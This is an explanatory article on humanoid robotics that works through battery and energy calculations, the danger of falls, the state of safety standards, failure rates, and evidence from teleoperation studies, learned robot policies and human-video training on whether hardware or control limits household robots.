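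### Fat, batteries and the cost of walking

Burden and colleagues estimate that body fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy as a battery of the same weight, but their supplement gives 6.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for fat and 0.2 for batteries, a ratio of about 33. The ratio of 50 is probably based on the raw energy in fat, before the body loses about 30% of it making the chemical fuel that muscles use. Muscles then waste about 70% of the energy they receive, while a good motor wastes as little as 10%. After these losses, a kilogram of fat produces about 11 times as much movement as a kilogram of battery.

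How far a runner gets on its energy depends on its cost of transport, the energy it uses to move a unit of its weight over a unit of distance:

cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance)

With energy in joules, weight in newtons and distance in metres, the result has no units, so it can be used to compare runners of different sizes. A lower number is better.

In Burden and colleagues' review, the record for walking on one charge is 65 km, set in 31 hours by Ranger, a robot from Cornell University. Ranger weighs 9.9 kg (about 97 newtons), including a battery of about 2.3 kg. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the battery would hold about 1.66 million joules. Dividing that energy by Ranger's weight times the distance it walked (97 newtons × 65,000 meters) gives a cost of transport of about 0.26. Burden and colleagues put Ranger's cost of transport at half that of a walking person.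 But Ranger walked on a smooth track at about 2 km per hour, and a small rock could have tripped it.

Even so, a person can walk much farther than a robot on a kilogram of fuel. At twice Ranger's cost of transport, a 70 kg person would walk nearly 100 km on a kilogram of body fat, while a 70 kg robot as efficient as Ranger would walk about 4 km on a kilogram of battery.

Batteries make up about 9% of the weight of the four-legged robots in Burden's supplement, compared with 23% for Ranger. With a 9% share, the weight of the robot cancels out of the calculation:

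range in kilometres = 6.6 ÷ cost of transport

Such a robot would need a cost of transport below about 0.31 to run a half-marathon on one charge. Ranger's figure at a slow walk is close to that. In the Beijing race, judges recorded battery swaps. Lightning has two batteries that its crew can replace without shutting it down, according to an AI-generated digest in Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026). Its speed record therefore doesn't show how far a humanoid can run on one charge.

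For a robot that works mostly in one place, running time matters more than range:

running time = battery capacity ÷ power draw

Suppose a 60 kg humanoid devotes 9% of its weight to batteries, or 5.4 kg, which store about 1.1 kilowatt-hours. If it used as much energy per kilogram as a person walking at 5 km per hour, walking at that speed would take about 425 watts. Its computer and sensors might raise the total to 500 watts, so it would run for about 2.2 hours. An eight-hour shift would require 20 kg of batteries, a third of the robot's weight, and carrying the heavier batteries would use more power.

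Short battery life is a nuisance in a kitchen or factory but hardly a barrier, because the robot can plug itself in for about an hour or swap its battery. Battery weight is a more serious limit on farms and in rescue work, where the nearest socket may be far away. Petrol stores about 13 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery, even after the engine's losses, but its fumes are a problem indoors.

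A better way of walking also saves energy. *Human-Like Hip Motion Cuts Modeled Biped Robot Walking Energy by 14%* (Nandi, 2026) describes a computer model of a two-legged robot whose hips rise and fall as a person's do. Most of the saving came from the knee of the supporting leg. If the hips stay level, that knee has to stay bent, and its motor uses energy to hold the robot up. A 14% saving would let the robot walk about 16% further on the same battery.

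### How hard a robot falls

Brooks explains that people walk on springy legs, while most humanoids are much stiffer and use powerful motors to keep their balance. When a humanoid starts to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into its legs. The legs normally absorb this energy by pushing against the ground, but if the robot falls, they can swing through the air and hit someone with solid metal.

Brooks argues that how safe it seems to stand beside a small humanoid is little guide to the safety of standing beside a larger one. Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by eight. He concludes from *F* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration) that the larger robot needs eight times as much energy for the same acceleration.

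But that formula gives the force, and energy is force times distance. The distances double too, so the energy grows 16 times. The same holds for a simple fall:

energy of a fall = mass × gravity × drop in height

A robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, and its centre of mass drops twice as far, so a fall releases sixteen times the energy. Brooks's figure of eight is correct only if the larger robot's limbs move at the same speed as the smaller one's. The correction strengthens his conclusion.

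A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, roughly the energy of 15 of the hammer blows that the RAIPAL arm struck. If the robot topples like a rigid pole 1.7 metres long, its head hits the floor at about 25 km per hour. A half-size copy weighs 7.5 kg, and its centre of mass drops 0.4 metres, releasing about 29 joules, slightly less than one hammer blow.

Running is even more dangerous. At Tiangong Ultra's average speed over 100 metres, a 60 kg robot would have about 4,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than eight times as much as in the fall.

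Cutting the power is a common way to make an industrial machine safe, but a two-legged robot without power may collapse onto someone nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. He says he was much too close to Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, when it fell a few years ago. A robot kept 3 metres from people could not do most housework in a shared kitchen or help anyone out of bed.

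Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Kneeling lowers its centre of mass, so it would fall with less energy. But a robot that kneels whenever someone approaches can't do much work beside people.

### Safety rules for walking robots

Several companies, including Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X, expect to take humanoids out from behind their safety fences within about 18 months, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. Koetsier finds that the safety standards are far from ready.

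Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026) summarises a guide to five texts on the safety of humanoids and other legged robots from ISO, the international standards organisation. None had been published when they were reviewed for the guide. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. If the texts aren't published by then, makers will have to show that their robots comply without a finished ISO standard for humanoids.

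In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, yielding on contact and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards, and the standards lagged behind the technology.

Testing is difficult because homes are unpredictable. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies AI training data, told Koetsier that a robot might face children, pets, clutter, half-hidden objects and changing light all at once. He thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car makers in collecting data on failures and learning from them. Cass has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he is right that a polished demonstration shows little about rare accidents. If a robot hurt someone once every 10,000 hours, a hundred hours of video would probably show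 no injuries.

### Wear and repair

An adult takes about 10,000 steps a day, or 3.65 million a year, and can keep this up for decades because the body repairs itself. Broken bones heal, and many lizards and insects can shed a limb or tail to escape a predator and still run. Burden and colleagues report that robots lose most of their range and agility when a limb is damaged. Even without an accident, their gears and bearings wear until a technician replaces them.

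The usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures, or the total hours of operation divided by the number of failures. If failures happen at a steady rate, the chance of getting through a job without one is:

chance of no failure = *e*^(−hours worked ÷ mean time between failures)

A robot with a mean time between failures of 100 hours has a 92% chance of completing an eight-hour shift. At that rate, a household robot that worked two hours a day would need help about every seven weeks. A company running 1,000 of these robots on eight-hour shifts would face about 80 breakdowns per shift.

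Races and demonstrations are too short to measure how often a robot fails. Zhou reports that in April the Chinese company AgiBot livestreamed its robots working an eight-hour shift on a tablet assembly line. Eight hours without a fault from a single robot would show, with 95% confidence, only that its mean time between failures is at least 2.7 hours. Showing a mean of at least 1,000 hours with the same confidence would take about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 375 shifts.

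Honor's testing totaled 40,000 runs and 3,000 km, according to Caixin's digest. At Lightning's race pace, that is about 120 hours of running, or 15 eight-hour shifts. Even if nothing had broken, this would show only that the mean time between failures was at least about 40 hours. Running at that pace is much harder on a robot than standing at a sink, so a household robot might last longer. A buyer would need failure records from many robots doing the same kind of work, and the time and cost of each repair.

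## Whether the limit is the machine or its control

When a robot fails at a chore, engineers can check whether its body is the cause by giving the same body a better controller. A person can teleoperate the robot, or do the task while holding its gripper in their hand. Engineers can also train a better policy.

If an operator gets a robot to hang up a coat, the robot's motors are strong enough and its fingers the right shape to do it at that speed. A failure is much weaker evidence about the hardware, because the operator may have had a poor view or no sense of how hard the gripper was squeezing, or a policy may have had too little training data. A failure shows that the hardware is the limit only when someone can identify the physical cause, as with the gripper that was too wide for a shirt sleeve.

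A person holding the gripper still uses their own arm and eyes, and keeps much of their sense of force because the handle transmits forces to the palm. Success therefore shows only that the gripper is adequate, and the robot's arm or sensors might still be inadequate. But failure is stronger evidence against the gripper than it would be in teleoperation. Anyone can try a rough version of this test with two pairs of kitchen tongs, which are good enough to load a dishwasher but not to peel an orange cleanly.

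Generalist, a company that trains AI models for robots, records people working with a pair of handheld grippers. The test tasks in its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) include opening zips, unscrewing jars and taking money out of wallets. The demonstrations, some by people and some by the robot, each lasted 3 to 12 seconds, so simple grippers can do such jobs quickly.

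A more capable hand can do worse than a simple one if it is too hard to control. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), Benjie Holson recalls working in 2008 on a robot with a 22-degree-of-freedom hand on one side and a big two-fingered gripper on the other. The complex hand was so hard to control that he used the gripper for most teleoperated tasks.

### Teleoperation compared with bare hands

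Teleoperated robots can do many simple tasks reliably, but slowly. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares four ways of controlling a two-armed robot against a human baseline, presumably people using their own hands. People picked up a pen in about 7 seconds, and operators using the best control system took about 31. Both succeeded in all 40 attempts. Folding a towel took operators 157 seconds with the fastest system and 234 with the slowest, which used virtual reality.

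Some of this slowness comes from the operators' inexperience rather than from the machine. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) timed people guiding an eye-surgery instrument by hand and by teleoperation. On the fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 by teleoperation. The teleoperated instrument moved at about a quarter of the speed, and operators broke the task into 58 movements instead of about 17. Over the four attempts, the difference in time shrank by about 27 seconds per attempt. The difference in speed didn't detectably change, so people seem to have improved by stopping less often rather than by moving faster.

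Operators also do worse when they can't feel what the robot is touching. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people controlled a robot hand with and without touch feedback. Feedback raised the success rate in all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. It made moving an egg 13% faster but passing an object from hand to hand 40% slower, perhaps because people took more care.

Four of the operators also tried a task with a simulated cube. They succeeded 35% of the time without touch feedback or a software aid that constrained the hand's movement, and 75% of the time with both. The samples are small, but the 35% result alone might have been mistaken for a limit of the hand.

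*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Physical Intelligence, compared people and a policy on the same robot. Ten of the company's most experienced operators were asked to fold T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, but none had folded a shirt with these arms, and they got no practice beforehand. The policy's training data included no recordings of these arms folding laundry either.

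| Controller | Shirts folded successfully | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 policy | 80% | 85.6% |

With only about 30 human attempts, a difference of 0.6 points is less than one shirt, so replacing the policy with a skilled person would have gained little on this task. That could mean the arms caused the remaining failures. Ai and colleagues found the arms harder to teleoperate than the company's lighter robots and less suited to precise grasps. But the study doesn't rule out that operators who had practised for a week would have folded nearly every shirt.

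### Brooks's argument about touch data

Even if the hardware is often adequate, more training may not be enough if it is the wrong kind. Brooks argued in September 2025 that the training most humanoid companies had chosen would not work. Figure and Tesla, for example, were collecting video of people doing chores to train their robots, which Brooks thinks leaves out the most important information.

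His argument begins with three successes of end-to-end learning, in which a system learns to turn an input into a final output without people programming the steps between. In each case, he says, engineers had already found a good way to capture and prepare the input.

- **Speech.** Programs that turn speech into text usually don't learn from the raw microphone signal. Engineers boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. Much of this technique comes from telephone engineers, who had to compress calls without making the speaker unintelligible.
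- **Images.** A camera produces a long stream of numbers. Software arranges them in a grid so that neighbouring points stay together, and a convolutional network then looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima, who pioneered this design, took the idea from research on the brains of cats and monkeys.
- **Text.** Writing had already turned language into symbols that people can store and copy. Language models split English into about 50,000 kinds of fragment, such as "dog" and "ing", and represent each as a list of numbers. In GPT-3 the list has 12,288 numbers, and fragments with related uses have similar lists.

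People can't record and replay touch as they can video, and researchers don't fully understand which parts of the sensation matter. Brooks concludes that a company that collects only video is collecting the wrong data, however much it collects.

He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Their policies react from moment to moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He estimated that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

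The historical part of this argument is weaker than the point about touch. Many image models since 2020 have used transformers, which build in much less knowledge about vision than convolutional networks do, so engineered preparation may have been a useful shortcut when data was scarce rather than a requirement for success. The point about touch doesn't depend on this history. Video doesn't record force, and people with numb fingertips are clumsy. The point does depend on whether a policy needs to measure force or can infer enough of it from camera images.

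Brooks, who works with Holson at the robotics company Robust.AI, pointed to Holson's household tasks as examples of the dexterity a general-purpose humanoid would need. Those tasks soon became a test of Brooks's argument.

### Fifteen household tasks

Holson's challenge has five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. To win a medal, a robot has to do the task without human control, in a single unedited video at normal speed, and in no more than ten times the time Holson took.

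Holson designed the tasks to expose the weaknesses of robots that learn from teleoperated demonstrations. He argued that such robots could fold towels because folding a towel requires little force, fingers that only open and close, and a precision of one to three centimetres. He picked several tasks that he expected to need force sensing or a hand with many fingers, and estimated that the dress shirt task was 3 to 10 years away.

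Physical Intelligence published its results in December 2025. Its robots had parallel-jaw grippers and cameras, including some on the wrists, but no force sensors.

| Task | What Holson expected it to need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making a peanut butter sandwich | Force feedback | Done |
| Cleaning a window | Force feedback | Done |
| Turning a sock inside out | A dexterous hand with many fingers | Done, with about 8 hours of data |
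| Using a key | A dexterous hand with many fingers | Done, but the robot picked the key up from a table |
| Cleaning peanut butter off the gripper | A robot that can get wet | Done |
| Hanging up a dress shirt | A strong, dexterous hand that fits inside a sleeve | Physically impossible for this gripper |
| Peeling an orange by hand | Strong and precise fingertips | Physically impossible for this gripper, but done with a metal tool |

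Physical Intelligence further trained its existing robot model, π0.6, on each task it attempted, using under 9 hours of recorded data for most of them. It reports an average success rate of 52% and average progress of 72%, a measure that gives credit for partly finished attempts. The company says it made no special effort to maximize the success rate.

It also trained an ordinary vision-and-language model on the tasks, without the earlier robot training that π0.6 had received. That model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. The same hardware succeeded half the time with π0.6, so the difference came from earlier experience of controlling robots.

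Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026) counts 11 of the 15 challenges as completed. Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more. He had also expected the tasks to need force feedback, many fingers or waterproofing, but conceded "I was wrong on all those counts" in a statement reprinted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026).

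Holson explains that a camera near the fingers can detect force indirectly. When the gripper squeezes something, its rubber pads bend and the object may bend too. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife flexes and the bread sinks. Suppose a rubber pad bends by 1 millimetre for every 5 newtons. A camera that could detect a movement of a quarter of a millimetre would then detect a change in force of about 1.25 newtons, which is probably precise enough for a sandwich but too crude for a ripe raspberry. The method also fails when the camera can't see the contact, which is why touch sensors helped so much in the Toyota Research Institute's experiment with a marker inside an opaque bag.

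These results show that such tasks don't require touch sensors. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's criticism of video, because the robots learned from recordings of operators controlling them through each task many times, not from films of people. The recordings included the robots' movements as well as pictures.

They also don't show that extra fingers are useless. The robot could use a second gripper where a person would use more fingers. Holson's list of unclaimed medals in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* includes a version of the key task in which the key drops into one gripper and the robot has to put it in the lock without using the other. The robot would have to turn the key around within that one gripper, which parallel-jaw grippers do badly.

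Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a different robot, from the Chinese company Star Motion Era, has since peeled the orange without a tool in 1 minute and 47 seconds. The evidence is weak, because the article is a condensed summary of a press story and Holson's list shows the tool-free orange as unclaimed. If the report is right, the obstacle was Physical Intelligence's gripper and not robot hardware in general.

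### What a 52% success rate leaves open

A robot that succeeds at each chore 52% of the time will complete five in a row about 4% of the time. At 99% per chore, it would complete all five about 95% of the time. A video of one success shows that the machine can do the job, but a household needs it to succeed almost every time. Leaving a sock inside out is only a nuisance, but dropping a greasy pan can hurt someone.

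Holson's rules also let robots work slowly. A robot may take 40 seconds to do something that took him 4. That is tolerable overnight in an empty kitchen, but too slow for catching a glass that is sliding off a table. Since the robots never had to work at human speed, their results show little about whether cameras alone would be fast enough for quick corrections.

The biggest uncertainty is how well the robots would work in unfamiliar homes. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. He estimates that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data. If 9 hours is enough for one setting, two such steps would require 900 hours of data, which would take more than five months to record at 40 hours a week.

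Even so, he cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least 6. He expects reliability to take up most of that time. His example is Waymo, whose self-driving cars were on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

Holson's second set of challenges demands more of the hardware. Robots have to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, drive a nail flush with the wood, throw a yo-yo and sort a hand of cards while holding it. Sorting the cards requires fingers that can hold several things while moving one. Holson describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer", but patience doesn't help with the egg or the yo-yo, which leave no time for slow corrections.

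### Better policies in 2026

Since then, robot policies have become much more reliable on some tasks. In *GEN-1* (April 2026), Generalist reported success rates on three tasks for its new model, its previous model from November 2025, and a version of the previous model that had learned each task from scratch. Generalist describes the comparison between the new and previous models as like for like.

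| Task | From scratch | Previous model, GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Each of the GEN-1 results took only about an hour of robot data. Most of the model's experience came from more than half a million hours of recordings of people, who wore cheap devices while doing millions of activities. Training showed that the gripper was suitable, though the untrained version's failure with 98 out of 100 vacuum cleaners could easily have suggested that it wasn't.

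GEN-1 also worked faster than the earlier model. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, down from about 34, and packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as before. The box times count only the folding, from first contact to the finished box. Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from, partly because it also learns from its own attempts. A robot's speed under teleoperation is therefore not an upper limit on what its hardware can do. An operator may move slowly because the video is delayed or force feedback is missing, and a policy can learn to move without that hesitation.

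Generalist's long runs are better evidence of reliability than short clips. Its robots folded 86 T-shirts and more than 200 boxes, and packed more than 1,800 sets of blocks, without anyone stepping in. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would fold 200 boxes without a failure only about one time in seven, and would almost never pack 1,800 sets of blocks without one. The block-packing policy must be considerably better than 99%, at least under the conditions of that run. But the company chose which runs to publish, and it acknowledges that some tasks it tried didn't reach 99%.

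Other models need less training for each new job. By August, Generalist had a model that could attempt a task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks. After brief training on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, its success rate rose to 83%.

The π0.7 model that matched the shirt-folding experts also did several of Holson's tasks, such as making the sandwich and turning a T-shirt the right way out, without separate training for each. It performed nearly as well as the specialised policies that Physical Intelligence had trained a few months earlier. One reason is that the company found a way to use bad data. Its staff labelled recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale of 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The model could then learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them, because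 during use it is instructed to act as it would in a fast, high-quality recording. Without the labels, adding lower-quality recordings could make the policy worse. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence also gave its models a memory, which lets them do tasks that last more than ten minutes.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence believe that a lack of intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robotics back. They have an interest in this conclusion because they make the software, but experiments on their own robots and Generalist's support it for the tasks tested.

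The choice of tasks limits how far the conclusion extends. A company with two-fingered grippers will demonstrate jobs that those grippers can do, such as handling boxes, phones and T-shirts, and no one publishes a success rate for tasks that the robot can't attempt. The results show that control was the main limit on a growing list of jobs, but not what share of all household work is on that list or how long the grippers will last.

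### The 100,000-year data gap

Control may be the main limit on these tasks, and Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames the difficulty of good control on a shortage of training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that goes into training a large vision-and-language model. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote held about one year of experience, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he calculates, a robot dataset of comparable size would take 100,000 years to collect.

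This is a measure of scale more than a forecast, because it assumes collection never speeds up. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. If it grew tenfold every year, it would take five. Generalist's half a million hours already come to about 57 years of continuous activity, although the recordings are of people, not robots.

Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. After GEN-1 had learned from people, an hour of robot data per task was enough for it to fold boxes reliably. A robot that could do any chore in any home would presumably need far more, but the figure of 100,000 years comes from a comparison with language models, not from measuring what robots need.

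Goldberg explains why simulation and online video have been disappointing sources of training data for robots. Simulated robots learn to walk and do backflips well, but simulation works less well for handling objects, which depends on tiny changes in shape and friction. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover the exact movements of hands and objects from it. What robots can learn from human video also depends on how closely their bodies resemble people's.

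He proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs and recording data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. These machines combine learned models with conventional engineering, in which programmers write explicit rules for geometry, motion and force. A machine drops a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. The work pays for the data collection, but the data is mostly about packages, and it is unclear how much it would help a robot handle a duvet.

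The data shortage explains several results that a hardware limit can't. Physical Intelligence's comparison model was given the same tasks to learn but never completed one, because it had no earlier robot training. Generalist's success rates rose from an average of 19% without such training to 99% with the newest version of it. Motors and grippers can't account for differences that large between policies. But if data is scarce partly because robots are expensive, break often and need patient operators, better hardware would also help end the shortage.

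### A robot cannot record what it cannot sense

Hardware also affects what each hour of data contains. Suppose two operators use a robot to scrape dried sauce off a steel worktop, one pressing with 2 newtons and the other with 20. Steel barely gives, so the cameras and joint sensors record almost the same movement, but only the harder scrape removes the sauce. Without a force sensor, the recordings don't include the force that made the difference. A policy trained on a thousand more of them would learn how to move the arm but not how hard to press. Physical Intelligence's method works when something visibly bends, but very little bends in this task.

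Operators can also use information that the robot never receives. Someone who controls a robot from across the room watches it directly, perhaps from a better angle than its cameras have. They may notice a cup wobbling and slow down, while the recording shows only that the arm slowed down. Success under this kind of teleoperation therefore shows that the robot's arms and grippers are good enough for the task, but its cameras and sense of touch may still not provide enough information for it to learn the task.

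Adding a touch sensor later doesn't add touch to the data already recorded. If a company has recorded 10,000 hours without touch, a policy can still learn from them what things look like and how to move, but it can learn about touch only from new recordings. Until there are enough of those, the new sensor may bring little benefit. The company might then reasonably decide that the sensor isn't worth its price and keep collecting data without it. The success of robots that use only cameras makes that decision easier.

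Some researchers are trying to record movement and touch together. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove, about 10 centimetres from their own hand. The robot's fingers copy the person's finger movements, and the person feels some of the resistance at the joints. The robot hand has touch sensors on its fingers and palm, so each recording pairs a human movement with the robot hand's touch readings. Brooks thinks the device still captures only a small part of human touch. But unlike a video of someone washing up, it collects the missing data from the same kind of hand that will later use it.

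## Whether a robot's body has to resemble a human one

Makers of humanoid robots usually argue first that doors, stairs, worktops and tools suit the human body, so a robot of the same shape should be able to use them without changes to the building. They add that such a robot can learn from video of people. Some researchers give a more theoretical reason, that a well-designed body needs less active control. All three arguments have some force, but none requires a complete copy of the human body.

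### Homes and tools built for people

Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, who says the choice is between millions of types of specialised robot and "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Hands are central to this argument. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* points out that tools, containers, cables and keyboards are all designed for a hand with five fingers, an opposable thumb and a sense of touch.

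Objects differ, though, in how much of a human body they require. A hook can open a kitchen drawer. Scissors need two finger-like parts that fit through the loops, and a spray bottle needs a hand that can hold the neck while one finger pulls the trigger. Legs help on stairs, but a robot with two arms at human height on a wheeled base could do most jobs on one floor. Unlike a two-legged robot, it would also stay upright if its power failed. Brooks expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast.

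In competitions, engineers have often done better with hands that look nothing like human ones. Fabisch and colleagues report that the winner of the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a 2015 contest in which robots took products off shelves, used suction. A suction cup needs only one reasonably smooth surface, so it can lift a box from a tightly packed shelf where fingers could not get around the sides. A cup 4 cm across with half an atmosphere of suction holds about 63 newtons, the weight of more than 6 kg. Suction works poorly on a woollen sock, which lets air through, and on a fork, which has hardly any flat surface.

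In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, 15 of the 25 teams used hands with three or four fingers and fewer motors than joints. No team used a human-like hand with a motor for every joint. A human-like hand isn't always best even when a person controls it. At the Cybathlon, a competition for assistive technology, the winner of a race for people with powered arm prostheses used a hook that the wearer operated with body movements. These contests took place years ago, when five-fingered hands were worse than they are now, so they show only that such hands were not worth the trouble then.

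The surroundings can also change to suit the robot. Brooks describes how parcels and suction cups have developed together, with sellers switching to soft packages partly because suction cups pick them up quickly. Homes have likewise changed to suit dishwashers and washing machines, which do their jobs without copying the way a person holds a sponge or wrings out a shirt.

The case for a general-purpose robot is strongest for jobs that specialised machines leave to people, such as loading the dishwasher. Suppose a household has thirty chores that each take ten minutes a week. Thirty specialised machines would each stand idle 99.9% of the time, while one general robot could do all the chores in five hours a week. This is a good argument for a machine that can do many things, but a weaker one for two legs and ten fingers, because a wheeled robot that changes its own grippers could be general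 too.

### How a robot copies a human hand

Figure also says that humanoids can learn from everyday video because their "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own", where kinematics means the way their joints move. If this is right, a human-like body lets a robot learn from far more experience than its operators could record by teleoperation.

The hard part is turning video of a hand into motor commands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the chip company NVIDIA, did this for 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. The software first worked out how the camera had moved, since people turn their heads while they work. It then located 21 points on each hand in three dimensions. It recorded the wrist's movement relative to where it was at the start of each short stretch of action, so the result didn't depend on where the person was standing.

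The last step, retargeting, converts the pose of the human fingers into joint angles for a robot hand. A typical method looks for the angles that minimise this mismatch:

mismatch = Σ ‖*hᵢ* − *rᵢ*(*q*)‖²

Here *hᵢ* is the position of point *i* on the human hand, adjusted for size, and *rᵢ*(*q*) is the matching point on the robot hand at joint angles *q*. The sum runs over all the points, and the robot's joint limits rule out some angles. Zheng and colleagues retargeted to a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, so most human finger poses had a fairly close equivalent. On a parallel-jaw gripper, most of the points have no counterpart.

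Even a small mismatch between a robot's hand and a person's matters when the hand touches something. If the robot's fingertips are thicker, the same joint angles may crush a grape or leave a gap beside a pen. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a method called TopoRetarget, which tries to preserve both the shape of the hand and where it touches the object. It reduced the average contact error to 7.7 mm, which is still about the thickness of a pen, but as a starting point for reinforcement learning it raised the success rate for spinning a pen in simulation from 46.9% to 87.5%.

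Video also leaves out how hard the person pressed. People can wear touch-sensing gloves while they work, but *Motus2* (2026) explains that a glove made for a person doesn't fit current robot hands, which often have overlong little fingers and are sometimes much thicker. The readings from a person's glove therefore don't correspond to those from a robot's. Software can partly convert between them. A method called TactAlign transferred the skill of screwing in a light bulb from people to a robot, but without the conversion its average success rate fell to 28%.

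Robots also differ from people in timing and viewpoint. A robot's motors respond with their own delays, and *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) notes that its cameras may sit at a different height and see a different area from a camera on someone's head. The difference in viewpoint is the easiest to remove, because moving a camera is much cheaper than redesigning a hand. *EgoStudy* (2026) points to research showing that differences in movement can limit what a robot learns even when the software tracks the human hand accurately.

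### Grippers that learn from hands

In a study at Physical Intelligence, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether robots with two-fingered grippers could learn from people. They treated a person as one more kind of robot. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four chores, then trained the company's π0.5 model on equal parts of this data and robot data from the most similar tasks. For each chore, only the human recordings covered what the robot would face in the test.

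| Chore | Shown only by people | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The figures for the first two chores are success rates, and those for the others measure how many items the robot put in the right place. A robot that put eggs into two cartons at random would get about half of them right, so without the human data the model's sorting was close to random.

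These gains came despite the differences between a human hand and a gripper. Kareer and colleagues tracked the palm and two fingers to estimate where a gripper would be, but they found it too hard to judge from video how far it should have opened, so the model learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone. The robot therefore learned from people where to go and what to do with each object, but not a new way of grasping. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn the outline of a chore from people without having human hands, but much weaker evidence that it can learn tasks that depend on skilled finger movements, such as peeling an orange.

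The human recordings helped only when the model had already had varied training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the test with versions of the model that had trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's data for the same type of robot. The human data brought no benefit at 0% and 25%, and may have done harm at first on the dresser task. It helped substantially at 75% and above, and more still when the model had also trained on other types of robot. Human and robot recordings formed separate clusters in the model's internal representations when it had little earlier training, but the clusters overlapped when its training was more varied.

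The results from Kareer and colleagues support the conclusion that a model with broader experience can make better use of a body unlike its own. A larger model might do so as well, but they didn't test this, since they varied the training data and not the size of the model.

Human data was also not always a good substitute for robot data. On the egg and dresser tasks, it worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the robot itself, but on clearing a table, robot data was clearly better. Recordings from a different model of robot arm helped with table clearing about as much as recordings of people did, and neither matched data from the robot itself.

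### More video and closer matches

Research in 2026 used far more human video, often with hands that have many fingers. Zheng and colleagues found that the error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily as they added data:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

*L* is the average squared error and *D* is the amount of video. The paper gives *D* in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error at 20,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data then reduces the error by about 0.002, from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The trend can't continue forever, because the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

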